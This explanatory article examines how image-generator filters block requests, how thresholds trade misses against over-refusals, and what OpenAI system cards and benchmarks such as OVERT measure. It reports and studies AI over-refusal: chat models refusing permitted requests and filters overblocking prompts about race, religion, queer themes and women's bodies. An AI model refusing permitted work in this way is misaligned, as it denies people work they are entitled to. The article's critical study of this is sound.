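# How filter strictness in image generators changes after launch

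## How image generators block requests, and what strictness means

An image generator is a program that makes pictures from written requests, called prompts ("a lighthouse in fog, watercolor"). Many generators can also alter a photograph that the user uploads. Developers train them on huge collections of captioned images. The American company OpenAI used hundreds of millions for DALL·E 2, which came out in 2022. Google, Midjourney, Microsoft, Meta and xAI now offer image generators too. In September 2026, OpenAI said its own image tools were producing more than 3 billion pictures a week (*OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with faster generation and precise editing*, 2026).

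Image generators can produce a convincing nude of a real person or a picture of a riot that never took place. Providers therefore build in filters, which are any measures that stop the generator from making an image or showing it. Strictness is how readily a generator blocks. Filters make two kinds of error. A miss is an image that breaks the provider's rules but still reaches the user. An over-refusal is a blocked request that the rules allow. *OVERT* (2025), a large test set built to measure over-refusal, found it widespread among leading generators. Companies have to choose how strict to be before they know what people will do with the tool, and most have changed that choice after launch.

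### Where a request can stop

Suppose it is March 2025, and OpenAI has just built a new image generator into ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. A drama teacher wants a poster for a student production of *Macbeth*. She uploads a photograph of her lead actor, who is nineteen and looks younger, and asks ChatGPT to show him in a realistic scene with a dagger and blood on his hands.

The earliest obstacle to the teacher's request is the training data. A generator that saw little gore in training will draw gore badly, so providers remove some pictures before training. For DALL·E 2, OpenAI used classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, to separate violent or sexual images from everything else. It set them to miss as few of these images as possible, and they removed roughly 5% of the data, most of it harmless. OpenAI accepted this loss because it can teach a model new things later with more data,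 while making a model forget something is much harder. The filters also unintentionally reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14%, but of "man" by only 6%, and an experimental model trained on filtered data drew almost nothing but men for the prompt "a ceo". OpenAI corrected for this by giving more weight to the kinds of pictures the filters had thinned out. Filtering training data produces no error message, so the teacher would just get a poor picture.

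The chat model checks the request next. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a setup in which ChatGPT reads the request first and can decline to start the image generator, in which case the user gets a refusal in words. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's risks, safeguards and test results. OpenAI has since changed this early check. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a set of dedicated safety classifiers, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), five months later, describes a language model that compares the request with the policy.

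If the chat model passes the request on, a further check examines the text and the uploaded photograph. A provider may also keep a blocklist of words or names that trigger a refusal. OpenAI compared every upload with known images of child sexual abuse, and a classifier then sorted it into one of three groups: no realistic person, realistic adult, or realistic child. At launch, nobody could edit a realistic photograph of a child. OpenAI tuned the classifier to label doubtful cases "child" and acknowledged that it might misclassify younger-looking adults. The teacher's request could well fail at this step, even though the rules allow her to edit a photograph of a nineteen-year-old. The block would be an over-refusal, which OpenAI knowingly accepted so that the classifier would miss fewer children.

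If the photograph passes, the generator draws the poster, and another check examines the finished picture before the teacher sees it. This check is necessary because innocuous prompts can produce forbidden pictures. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that an early version sometimes returned suggestive images for a prompt about a person enjoying a picnic. For its 2025 generator, OpenAI checked finished pictures with classifiers and a "monitor", a model trained to reason about how the content policy applies to an image. OpenAI generally permitted violence in fiction but tried to prevent realistic, graphic violence "in certain contexts", so bloody hands on a theater poster could be allowed or blocked.

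These checks overlap a good deal. OpenAI reports that in its own test of Images 2.0, the check on the finished picture would have caught 598 of 685 violating images by itself, and the check on the request caught another 60. But it is hard to tell from outside which check blocked a picture. Google's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* says that software developers who use its generator Imagen may receive fewer pictures than they asked for, with no reasons given unless they request them. In its developer guide to image generation, OpenAI promises at most the stage of the block (input or output) and a broad label such as "violence", and withholds the underlying scores.

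### Scores and thresholds

Many classifiers give a picture or prompt a score for how strongly it resembles forbidden content. The provider picks a threshold, and the system blocks anything that scores above it. In a hypothetical example, a generator makes 1,000 pictures, 50 of which break the rules, and a classifier scores each one from 0 to 1.

| Block above | Violating pictures blocked | Misses | Harmless pictures blocked |
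|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 42 | 8 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 49 | 1 | 240 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 blocks 12 more violating pictures and 50 more harmless ones. Lowering it again to 0.2 blocks only 7 more violating pictures but another 180 harmless ones. Even at 0.5, 60 of the 102 blocked pictures are harmless, because harmless pictures outnumber violating ones nineteen to one.

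Changing the threshold can reduce false alarms or missed violations, but only by increasing the other. To reduce one without increasing the other, the provider needs a better classifier. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI retrained its classifier for sexual imagery on cleaner data. On one of its test sets, false alarms fell from 22.3% to 10.4%, while the share of violating pictures caught barely changed. So complaints may drop after an update because the company improved the classifier rather than relaxed the filter.

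Google lets customers choose the threshold at which Imagen blocks content. Google's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* lists three levels. The strictest blocks anything that scores low or above, the default blocks medium and above, and the most permissive blocks only high scores, with a warning that it may let through more objectionable content. For its Gemini models, Google also distinguishes how likely content is to be harmful from how severe the harm would be, and the default method described in its *Safety and content filters* takes both into account.

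The word "threshold" can mislead. Google calls Imagen's strictest level the "highest safety threshold", although it blocks at the lowest scores. OpenAI wrote that it had "lowered the threshold" on DALL·E 3's training-data filters, meaning that they removed less. A change's effect on the number of blocks is a safer guide to strictness than the word "raised" or "lowered".

### What a provider can change after launch

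Thresholds and blocklists are the quickest to change because neither is part of the generator. A provider can adjust a threshold or add a name to a blocklist within hours, and Google lets customers set Imagen's threshold for each request. Providers can also use different thresholds in different places. For its video generator Sora 2, OpenAI applied stricter ones to material that appeared in the app's social feed.

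Providers can switch off a feature about as fast. Sora 2 launched without the ability to turn one video into another, and Imagen has a separate setting for people that allows all ages, adults only, or nobody. Switching a feature back on usually takes longer because the provider first wants a filter that can handle it. OpenAI gave no date for allowing edits to photographs of children and committed only to evaluating whether it could do so safely.

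A company can also change who may use a generator without changing the generator itself. OpenAI tested an early version of DALL·E 3 with a small group before the public release. In 2025 it barred children under 13 from its products and tried to stop users it believed to be under 18 from making certain kinds of pictures. Geoblocking, which turns off a function for users in certain countries, works the same way and just as fast, without changing the pictures other users get.

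A company can publish a new written rule in minutes, but the rule has no effect until a filter enforces it, and how long that takes depends on the kind of filter. A traditional classifier learns a rule from thousands of examples that people have labeled, so a new rule requires new examples and more training, as OpenAI explains in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). A newer kind of filter is a reasoning model that processes the policy text each time it judges something, so staff can change the filter by rewriting the text. OpenAI uses an internal tool of this kind for image generation and for Sora 2, and reports that it can update a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. With such a tool, much of the strictness depends on the policy's wording rather than on a number. However, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some launches, and a classifier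 trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still sort content more accurately.

Anything that depends on what the generator learned in training is the slowest to change. A provider that filtered the data too heavily can add the missing pictures in further training, but one that filtered too lightly has to train a new model or rely on the outer checks to block what the old one can draw. Providers therefore have a reason to err on the strict side with training data, even when they mean to be lenient elsewhere.

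### Rules, filters and tuning

People who call a generator "censored", or say it has "no guardrails", may be objecting to any of three things, which have different remedies: its written policy, the filter that enforces the policy, or tuning, which changes the images the model does produce.

Sometimes the problem is in the policy. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang (2025), OpenAI's head of model behavior, recalled that the model used to refuse requests such as "make this person heavier". There were no clear guidelines for such requests, and the refusals implied that being heavier was offensive. In the drama teacher's case, the policy allows her request, but a classifier misjudged her actor's age. Rewriting the policy would not help her, but a different threshold or a better classifier might.

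Developers can change what an image generator produces without blocking any requests. When OpenAI tested DALL·E 3 on early users, the people in the images were mostly white, young and female, so it adjusted how ChatGPT rewrites prompts to make it specify a wider range of people. The rewriting sometimes went too far. OpenAI documented one case in which a prompt about a kingdom of tiny potato kings was rewritten to include a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles. The user has a fair complaint, but loosening the filters wouldn't fix it.

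The line between filtering and tuning isn't always clear. ChatGPT rewrote prompts for DALL·E 3 to remove the names of public figures, so a request for Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii became one for "a political leader". Users saw no refusal, but the rewriting helped prevent the forbidden picture. Images 2.0 has a "thinking" mode that OpenAI trained to turn harmful requests into harmless pictures, and a generator trained this way can block less without being more permissive. OpenAI reports that on prompts written to provoke violations, 6.7% of the images from that mode broke the rules before any filter acted, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary mode.

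A tool can be strict on one subject and lax on another, so "strict" is a poor description of a whole product. In 2023, DALL·E 3 refused to imitate living artists and tried to block all pictures of public figures. In 2025, the GPT-4o generator still refused to imitate living artists but allowed pictures of adult public figures, who could opt out. It barred edits to children's photographs but permitted hateful symbols in an educational or critical context. Imagen computes a score for health content but, according to Google, doesn't filter on it.

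A higher block rate for one subject doesn't necessarily mean that a filter is stricter about it. In OpenAI's test of Sunburst, one of the two Images 2.5 models, 89.1% of the prompts designed to produce sexual violations were blocked, compared with 9.2% of the political ones. But 90.4% of the political prompts produced a harmless picture, which left little to block, and violations got through at similar rates, 0.52% for sexual prompts and 0.35% for political ones. Every prompt in the test was an attempt to break the rules, so the figures don't show how often the same filters stop ordinary requests about either subject.

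## Measuring what a filter misses and what it wrongly blocks

To measure a filter, a provider runs test prompts through it and checks each outcome against the provider's rules. A filter that blocks everything gets a perfect score on a test that counts only misses, so a fair test must also count acceptable requests that were blocked. OpenAI counted both when it launched GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025.

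### Two scores and three sets of prompts

OpenAI's "not_unsafe" score is the share of cases in which the system avoided producing a forbidden picture, and its "not_overrefuse" score is the share in which the system avoided refusing a permitted request. OpenAI calculated each score twice, once with only the checks on the request and the finished picture, and once with the chat model also free to refuse.

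OpenAI drew its test prompts from three sources. Outside testers did red teaming, deliberately trying to make the system break its rules, and OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test. It also generated thousands of synthetic conversations that probed each part of its policy, and used written prompts that reflected realistic requests.

| Test prompts | not_unsafe, without and with chat refusals | not_overrefuse, without and with chat refusals |
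|---|---|---|
| Outside red teaming | 0.955, 0.971 | 0.941, 0.856 |
| Synthetic conversations | 0.969, 0.975 | 0.899, 0.830 |
| Realistic prompts | 0.929, 0.932 | 0.996, 0.993 |

On the red teamers' prompts, the chat model's refusals cut unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised over-refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. On the realistic prompts, its refusals had little effect, cutting unsafe results from 7.1% to 6.8% and raising over-refusals from 0.4% to 0.7%.

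The likely reason is that red teamers test the limits of the rules, so even their harmless requests tend to resemble forbidden ones. Those are the requests that a cautious chat model wrongly refuses. An over-refusal rate therefore depends on the prompts as well as the filter, and 14.4% and 0.7% are both correct for the same system. A horror illustrator's experience may be closer to the higher figure and a greeting-card designer's to the lower one.

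Unexpectedly, the realistic prompts also produced more unsafe results than the red teamers' prompts did, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. It chose the realistic prompts from across its safety categories, so they aren't a random sample of what people type into ChatGPT. It also doesn't report how many prompts in each set were harmless, so the scores can't be converted into counts of blocked requests.

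The chat model's caution increased over-refusals mostly for violent, abusive or hateful imagery. On OpenAI's 1,266 red-teaming examples in that category, the chat model reduced unsafe results from 8.6% to 4.8% but raised over-refusals from 8.3% to 20.5%. On 364 examples about erotic content, unsafe results fell from 2.9% to 2.1% and over-refusals rose from 8.8% to 11.6%. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful gore is hard to separate from violence with a creative, educational or documentary purpose, and the drama teacher's bloody dagger is a borderline case. There were only 25 human-written examples for instructions for illicit activities, too few to show much, since a single example changes the rate by four percentage points.

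### The classifier that looks for children

OpenAI also published results for the classifier that stops users from editing realistic photographs of children. It tested the classifier on nearly 4,000 images, including 1,113 realistic pictures of children. The classifier labeled 97% of those 1,113 pictures "child" (a recall of 0.97). Of all the images it labeled "child", 80% were realistic pictures of children (a precision of 0.80).

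A recall of 0.97 means the classifier caught about 1,080 of the 1,113 pictures and missed about 33. Those 1,080 made up 80% of the pictures it labeled "child", so it labeled about 1,350 in total, about 270 of them wrongly. It wrongly labeled about eight pictures for every child it missed, and this imbalance was deliberate.

The classifier recognized 77.6% of the 919 realistic pictures of adults and got about 206 wrong. Even if it labeled all of those adults as children, about 60 of the 270 wrong "child" labels must have gone to pictures that weren't photorealistic, which the ban on editing didn't cover.

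The precision would probably be lower in daily use, where children would likely make up a smaller share of the images than the 28% in the test. The classifier wrongly labeled about 9% of the other test images as children. If people uploaded 10,000 pictures, 500 of them realistic pictures of children, and the error rates stayed the same, the classifier would catch 485 of the children and wrongly label about 890 other pictures. Nearly two thirds of its "child" labels would then be wrong.

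### What the 2026 system cards leave out

In April 2026, OpenAI tested Images 2.0 by generating 3,112 pictures from prompts it had written to provoke violations. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and by consensus 685 of them broke the rules. The filters would have caught 658 of those and missed 27, which is 3.9% of the violating pictures and 0.9% of all the pictures. OpenAI reports a "safe output" rate of 99.1%, which is a share of all 3,112 pictures, and more than three quarters of the safe outputs were pictures that broke no rule.

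Which total the misses are divided by matters even more in the "thinking" mode, where 464 of 6,944 pictures broke the rules. The filters missed 58 of those 464, or 12.5%, about three times the share in the ordinary mode. But the 58 were only 0.8% of all pictures, slightly less than in the ordinary mode. The 12.5% better measures how good the filters are, while the 0.8% better reflects how often violating pictures reach a user who is trying to break the rules.

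Both figures depend on which violations OpenAI thought to test. *FVH-Bench* (2026) sent eleven generators requests for "functionally harmful" pictures, which are dangerous because of how people could use them, not because they look shocking. The generators refused 2.45% of the requests on average. GPT Image 2, the version of Images 2.0 that software developers use, had the highest rate, at 5.38%. Some of those pictures may be within OpenAI's rules and so not count as misses by its own standard. Still, a low miss rate on a company's own prompts is weak evidence about kinds of harm that those prompts don't cover.

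In September 2026 OpenAI compared the two Images 2.5 models, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0. Unsafe pictures would have reached the user for 1.09% of the prompts with Sunburst and 1.41% with Flare, against 1.64% with Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant, so they could plausibly be due to chance. Misses were so rare that a single picture could change a category's rate substantially. The rate for extremism fell from 2.56% with Images 2.0 to zero with both new models, but 2.56% is equivalent to one picture in 39.

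One significant change was a rise in the share of prompts that produced a harmless picture, from 75.2% with Images 2.0 to 77.0% with Sunburst and 79.4% with Flare. The share that ended in a block fell accordingly.

Only figures from the same card can be safely compared. The April card implies a miss rate of 0.87% for Images 2.0, while the September card gives 1.64%, nearly twice as high. OpenAI doesn't explain the gap, and the prompts, the grader or the filters may have changed in between.

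Neither card gives an over-refusal rate. For Images 2.0, the grader found 2,427 of the 3,112 pictures harmless, but OpenAI doesn't report how many of those the filters would have stopped. That number would be a poor substitute for an over-refusal rate anyway, because every prompt was an attempt to break the rules. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Images 2.5 blocks ordinary requests more often than its predecessor, or whether OpenAI's filters have become stricter or looser toward ordinary users since March 2025.

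Outside tests give some evidence about over-refusals. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools on the design of interactive stories, reports that GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital, so over-refusals still happen. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent the same model 5,493 requests for scenes related to social stereotypes. Only 18 produced no image, which suggests that over-refusals are rare for at least one kind of sensitive prompt. Neither test measures the over-refusal rate for the product as a whole.

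### OVERT's harmless prompts

*OVERT* was the first large test of over-refusal in image generators. It started with harmless questions that language models tend to refuse, such as how to "assassinate" a bad mood, and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to turn them into image requests. The existing questions about violence and discrimination were too mild to provoke refusals, so Gemini wrote new prompts for those categories from instructions.

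Gemini then discarded the prompts that it judged harmful. The researchers checked samples of 100 from each category and agreed with at least 92% of its "harmless" labels. Finally, they ran each prompt eight times through another model, Chameleon-7B, and kept only the prompts that it refused often enough. This left 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories. Gemini also rewrote some of them to produce 1,785 harmful counterparts. In one pair, the harmless prompt is for a stage production of *Macbeth* with a bloody dagger, much like the drama teacher's poster, and the harmful one is for a crime-scene photograph of a bloody dagger beside a body.

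The researchers tested five systems on a smaller set of 1,800 harmless prompts and on the harmful ones. They counted DALL·E 3 twice, once in ChatGPT and once through the API, the interface for software developers. Because they had to test the ChatGPT version by hand, they gave it only 100 prompts per category. In the table, a safe response is either a refusal or a harmless picture.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
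|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| DALL·E 3 through the API | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% |

*OVERT* used prompts selected as likely to provoke refusals, so the 51.7% doesn't measure how often ChatGPT refuses requests in daily use. The paper also used its own definition of "harmless" rather than each provider's rules. For example, it counts educational use of copyrighted characters as harmless, but a provider that forbids such use would be enforcing its policy correctly by refusing. Some of the refusals in the table therefore result from strict rules rather than filter errors.

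The two DALL·E 3 rows make a more informative comparison because both use the same generator. It refused 88% of harmless prompts about individuals' privacy when used in ChatGPT and 7.5% when used through the API, so an over-refusal rate for DALL·E 3 means little unless the product is named. *OVERT* suggests that OpenAI applied stricter policies in ChatGPT because ChatGPT serves a broader public.

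Counting refusals also misses users who get a picture of something other than what they asked for. To reduce over-refusal, the researchers tried having a language model reword the harmless prompts before they reached the generator. DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT then refused 3% of the prompts about illegal activities, down from 74%, but only 44% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning.

### Does a safer system have to refuse more?

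*OVERT* reports a rank correlation of 0.898 between over-refusal and safety, and calls this a fundamental trade-off. A value of 1 would mean that ranking the results by over-refusal gives the same order as ranking them by safety, and 0 would mean that the two orders are unrelated.

A single classifier with a movable threshold does face this trade-off, but a correlation across different systems is weaker evidence for it. The researchers plotted each system separately for four broad groups of subjects, and the five averages in the table give a lower correlation, 0.7. Much of that correlation comes from ChatGPT, which was strict on everything, and Stable Diffusion, which was strict on almost nothing. Among the three systems in between, DALL·E 3 through the API refused the fewest harmless prompts and also gave safe responses to harmful ones most often, so one system can do better than another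 on both measures.

Some refusals did not improve safety. On illegal activities, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless prompts and 67% of the harmful ones, and FLUX1.1 Pro also refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. One harmless prompt about planning heroin smuggling in a video game was refused, while its realistic counterpart was allowed. A filter that makes this kind of mistake can be improved to block fewer harmless prompts and miss fewer harmful ones at the same time.

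In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared seven newer detectors on prompts about nudity and violence. They set each detector to wrongly block 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, so that differences in caution wouldn't distort the comparison. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, the weakest detector caught 25% of the unsafe prompts and the strongest caught 95%.

The strongest detector was the researchers' own. Many generators build a picture in small steps, and at each step they calculate the next change twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The difference between the two results carries information about what the prompt adds to the picture. The new detector measures this difference after steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, feeds it to a simple classifier, and stops generating the picture if the score is too high.

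Li and colleagues then tested the detectors on 1,600 of *OVERT*'s harmless prompts. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, the new detector wrongly blocked 5.3% of them. A detector that reads only the prompt's text blocked 38.4%, although it had caught the fewest unsafe prompts in the earlier comparison. With a later generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the new detector wrongly blocked 8.3%, slightly more than a rival's 8.1%.

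The trainable detectors, including the new one, learned from 200 *OVERT* prompts, and nobody has shown that the advantage holds for subjects such as privacy or politics. Still, the results show that a filter can catch more harm without blocking more harmless requests. *OVERT*'s correlation describes the filters companies were using when the researchers tested them.

Progress has been uneven, though. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tested three general moderation systems on AI-generated pictures. On self-harm, OpenAI's system had a precision of 93.3% but a recall of 14.9%, so its flags were almost always right, but it missed about six in seven of the pictures it should have flagged. Amazon's Rekognition and Google's ShieldGemma caught more, around 60%, but their precision was roughly 9% to 18%, or about five to ten false alarms for each correct flag. For pictures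 that express stereotypes, the study found near-random performance that changing the threshold would not fix.

### Whose harmless requests get blocked

An average can hide large differences between groups of users. Dai and colleagues found that Nano Banana 2, a Google generator, returned no image for 21.2% of their requests overall, but for 44.0% of prompts about race and 29.9% of prompts about religion. GPT Image 2 returned no image for 0.3% of the same prompts. The researchers print four of the refused prompts, and none contains a slur, sex or violence. One asks for "Bangladesh's social environment toward women", and another describes a bartender who has just taken an order.

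The researchers attribute the refusals to the combination of a demographic word and a request for a description. That explanation doesn't fit the bartender example very well. Another possibility is that some prompts don't sound like requests for a picture, since Nano Banana 2 sometimes replied in text when the researchers used it interactively. The 44.0% may therefore include some replies that weren't refusals, but the gap between the two generators is still large enough to matter.

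Refusals can also depend on where a political scene is set. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) reports that DALL·E 3's refusals fell almost entirely on political prompts and were notably more common for non-Western countries. OpenAI's later GPT-Image refused less, with no major skew between regions. Imagen 3 refused none of the paper's prompts but had refused 29.1% of *OVERT*'s harmless ones, so again a filter's measured strictness depends heavily on the prompts used to test it.

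Research on text filters suggests one way such differences arise. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial text-moderation services and found that they relied heavily on words for groups of people. The services tended to flag neutral descriptions that contained words such as "Jews", "Gays" or "Muslims", and they missed coded hateful messages that didn't contain such words. The researchers didn't test image generators, but a filter that reads prompts could easily rely on such words too. If it did, people asking for pictures of their own communities would be blocked more often, and the filter would be no better at stopping hate.

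The evidence on how filters treat women's bodies comes from users and from tests of classifiers. For *Un-Straightening Generative AI*, Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues (2025) gave 13 queer artists access to DALL·E 3 for five weeks in early 2024. The system rejected 401 of their 2,092 prompts. One artist couldn't get a proper female sphinx in the style of the painter Gustave Moreau, and another said that adding women to any kind of scene met with "so much more pushback". A third entered the single word "intimacy" 24 times. The system refused five of those attempts, and none of the pictures it produced showed a same-sex couple.

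The study shows what kinds of harmless requests the filter blocked, including one that consisted only of the word "police", but the 401 rejections aren't a count of over-refusals. Some of the artists wanted erotic pictures, which OpenAI's rules restricted, and most were more interested in probing the system or trying to break it than in making finished work. With 13 participants and no comparison group, the study also can't show that queer artists got more refusals than other people would have.

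Tests of nudity classifiers make the artists' complaint about women more believable. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) cites a 2023 investigation which found that such classifiers tend to flag more pictures of women than of men as sexually suggestive. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) ran three classifiers on paintings and found 81 that all three wrongly labeled unsafe. Eleven of these were by a woman, Zinaida Serebriakova. All three classifiers flagged only 3 of the 54 works by Amedeo Modigliani in the collection. In a related comparison, the flagged pictures were no more explicit than the others, but they tended to place the body at the center with fewer objects around it. A generator that uses such a classifier to check finished pictures would probably block some figure studies because of their composition.

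Wrongful blocks can also go uncounted because people stop asking. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), queer participants discussed a classifier that removes sexually explicit images from social media. They expected it to associate queerness with sex and observed that creators who can't find out why a picture disappeared learn to censor themselves. If users of image generators do the same, the harmless requests they no longer make will be missing from any over-refusal rate based on real traffic.

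A filter can also block useful pictures because its rules prohibit them. *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients by artificial intelligence* tested four generators on requests for pictures of patients with 29 diseases. Adobe's Firefly produced no pictures of patients with HIV infection or liver cirrhosis, because Adobe's guidelines prohibited them. A medical teacher would find this as frustrating as a mistaken block, but it wouldn't count as an over-refusal because the filter followed its rules. Firefly could therefore score perfectly on a measure like not_overrefuse and still refuse every such request.

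## Choosing how strict to be at launch

A provider has to decide how many harmless requests it should be willing to block to stop one violating picture. That depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and how common violating requests are, and at launch the provider has to guess at both. Test scores only measure how often a filter makes each kind of mistake.

### When to block

Suppose a filter estimates that a request has a probability p of breaking the rules. Blocking does damage only if the request was harmless, so the expected cost of a block is (1 − p) times the cost of a wrong block. Allowing the request does damage only if it was violating, so the expected cost is p times the cost of a miss. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

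p > cost of a wrong block / (cost of a wrong block + cost of a miss)

If letting a violating request through is as bad as blocking a harmless one, the provider should block any request that is more likely than not to be violating. If it is 999 times as bad, the provider should block any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being violating, even one that is 99% likely to be harmless.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version of this rule. In its example, a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount. The bank should therefore refuse a large payment on weaker suspicion than a small one. By the same reasoning, an image generator needs a lower cut-off for blocking nudes of real people than for blocking cartoon gore.

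The formula can also favor leniency. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) assumed that wrongly flagging an honest edit was worse than missing a bad one. If a wrong flag is 30 times as bad as a miss, a classifier should flag only edits that are at least 97% likely to be vandalism. At higher ratios, the study's classifier did best by flagging nothing. Conversely, if missing a violation is harmful enough, the best setting is to block everything, and the provider may as well switch off the feature. OpenAI's launch ban on editing realistic photographs of children fits that pattern.

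The rule needs a true probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. Developers often train classifiers on a mix with far more violating examples than real traffic contains. Elkan shows how to correct for this. If half the training examples were violating but only one real request in a thousand is, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.1%, and a score of 0.9 to about 0.9%. In this case, a threshold of 0.5 would suit a provider that considers a miss 999 times as bad as a wrong block. The correction assumes that violating requests in real traffic resemble those in the training data, which is hard to know before launch.

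### A million requests

OpenAI's scores for the GPT-4o image generator, with and without the chat model's refusals, can be used in a rough worked example. Suppose users send a million requests, of which 1,000 are violating and 999,000 are harmless. OpenAI doesn't report how many prompts of each kind its tests contained, so we also have to assume that the scores can be read as error rates. A not_unsafe score of 0.955 then means that 4.5% of violating requests lead to a miss.

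On the red teamers' prompts, the chat model's refusals would prevent 16 of the 45 misses but wrongly block about 84,900 more requests, roughly 5,300 for each miss prevented. On the realistic prompts, they would prevent 3 misses and wrongly block about 3,000 more requests, roughly 1,000 per miss prevented. The ratio is worst on the synthetic conversations, where they would prevent 6 misses and wrongly block about 68,900 more requests, roughly 11,500 per miss prevented.

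If a miss is 999 times as bad as a wrong block, the extra refusals do more harm than good on the red teamers' prompts and the synthetic conversations. On the realistic prompts, the harm and benefit are almost exactly equal. That last result is uncertain because OpenAI rounds its scores to three decimal places. A reported difference of 0.003 could be anything from 0.002 to 0.004, so the true figure could be anywhere from 500 to 2,000 wrong blocks per miss prevented.

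The share of violating requests matters even more. The table shows how many harmless requests the chat model would block for each miss it prevents.

| Share of requests that are violating | Red teamers' prompts | Synthetic conversations | Realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 530 | 1,100 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,300 | 11,500 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 53,000 | 115,000 | 10,000 |

At a cost ratio of 999, the extra refusals are clearly worthwhile on the realistic prompts if 1 request in 100 is violating, but clearly not if only 1 in 10,000 is. The provider doesn't know the share of violating requests before launch, and that share can jump when a new kind of misuse spreads.

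How many wrong blocks to accept to prevent one miss is a matter of judgment, but measuring them in time makes the choice more concrete. If a user spends one minute rewording after each wrong block, then on the red teamers' prompts the chat model takes up nearly 90 hours of people's time for each miss it prevents. That is too long to prevent a gory poster, but most people would think it well worth it to prevent a fake nude of a fifteen-year-old.

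OpenAI's results by subject suggest that the chat model's refusals didn't reflect differences in how much harm misses do. If one request in a thousand violates policy, the red-teaming scores imply that, for violent, abusive or hateful imagery, the model's extra refusals wrongly blocked about 3,200 requests for each miss they prevented. For erotic content, the figure is about 3,500. If sexual misses do more harm, the extra refusals were easier to justify for erotic content, and OpenAI could have made the chat model less strict about violence.

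### Mistakes that can't be undone

A provider can change its filter as it learns, so it matters whether a mistake can be undone as well as how much harm it does. The provider can later lift a block that wrongly stopped the drama teacher from making her poster, though perhaps too late for the play, but nobody can recall a fake nude once it has gone around a school.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) models the adoption of AI in general over two periods. The technology brings a known benefit but may also do damage that outweighs it. People can find out only by using it, and the more widely they use it, the more likely they are to discover any damage.

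Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period and has a one-in-four chance of being harmful, in which case the damage is 4. The benefit and damage cancel out on average, so a launch gains nothing unless people learn from it. If society can reverse the launch, the best choice is to go to full scale immediately and withdraw the technology if it proves harmful. If the launch is irreversible, the best choice is half scale. A launch at scale x has a chance x of exposing the damage, and exposure prevents the remaining 1 − x of the expansion. The gain from learning is therefore proportional to x(1 − x), which is largest at one half.

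The effects of launching an image generator are only partly reversible. The provider can tighten a filter within hours to stop it from producing tasteless pictures, but intimate images that users have already shared remain in circulation. Gans's argument for a full-scale launch therefore applies to only some subjects.

How strict to be at launch also depends on how people learn about risks. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume that society learns about risks as time passes and conclude that adoption should be gradual. With image generators, red teamers find some problems before release, but others appear only when the public starts using the tool.

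### What blocked requests and small trials can't show

A lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. This is the selective labels problem, in which only one of two decisions produces an outcome to learn from. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls running into it when he advised a company on small loans. He could test a stricter rule on past records, because the company knew what had happened to every loan that rule would have refused. He couldn't test a looser rule that way, because nobody had made the extra loans it would have approved.

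A provider can use past traffic to find which delivered pictures a stricter filter would have stopped. The record of delivered pictures doesn't include those that only a looser filter would have allowed, but the provider still has the blocked prompts and can have staff review a sample. It can also generate pictures without showing them to the user, as OpenAI did in its April 2026 test of Images 2.0. Reviewers can judge whether such a picture breaks the rules, but they can't see what the user would have done with it.

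*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) calculates what a lender in this position should do. If the lender knew the chance that applicants would repay, it would lend whenever that chance was above a fixed cut-off. While it is unsure, it should also lend when its estimate is somewhat below the cut-off, because every loan provides information. It should become stricter as evidence builds up. Once it stops lending, it gets no new evidence and can never discover that it was too strict.

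This is a formal argument for starting out permissive, but Wei assumes that all applicants look alike and that each bad loan costs the same. A lender also loses its own money when it experiments, while a fake nude harms someone who gains nothing from what the provider learns.

Small trials can miss rare failures. After 10,000 requests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,300, at the 95% confidence level. At OpenAI's 3 billion pictures a week, that rate would mean about 900,000 failures a week.

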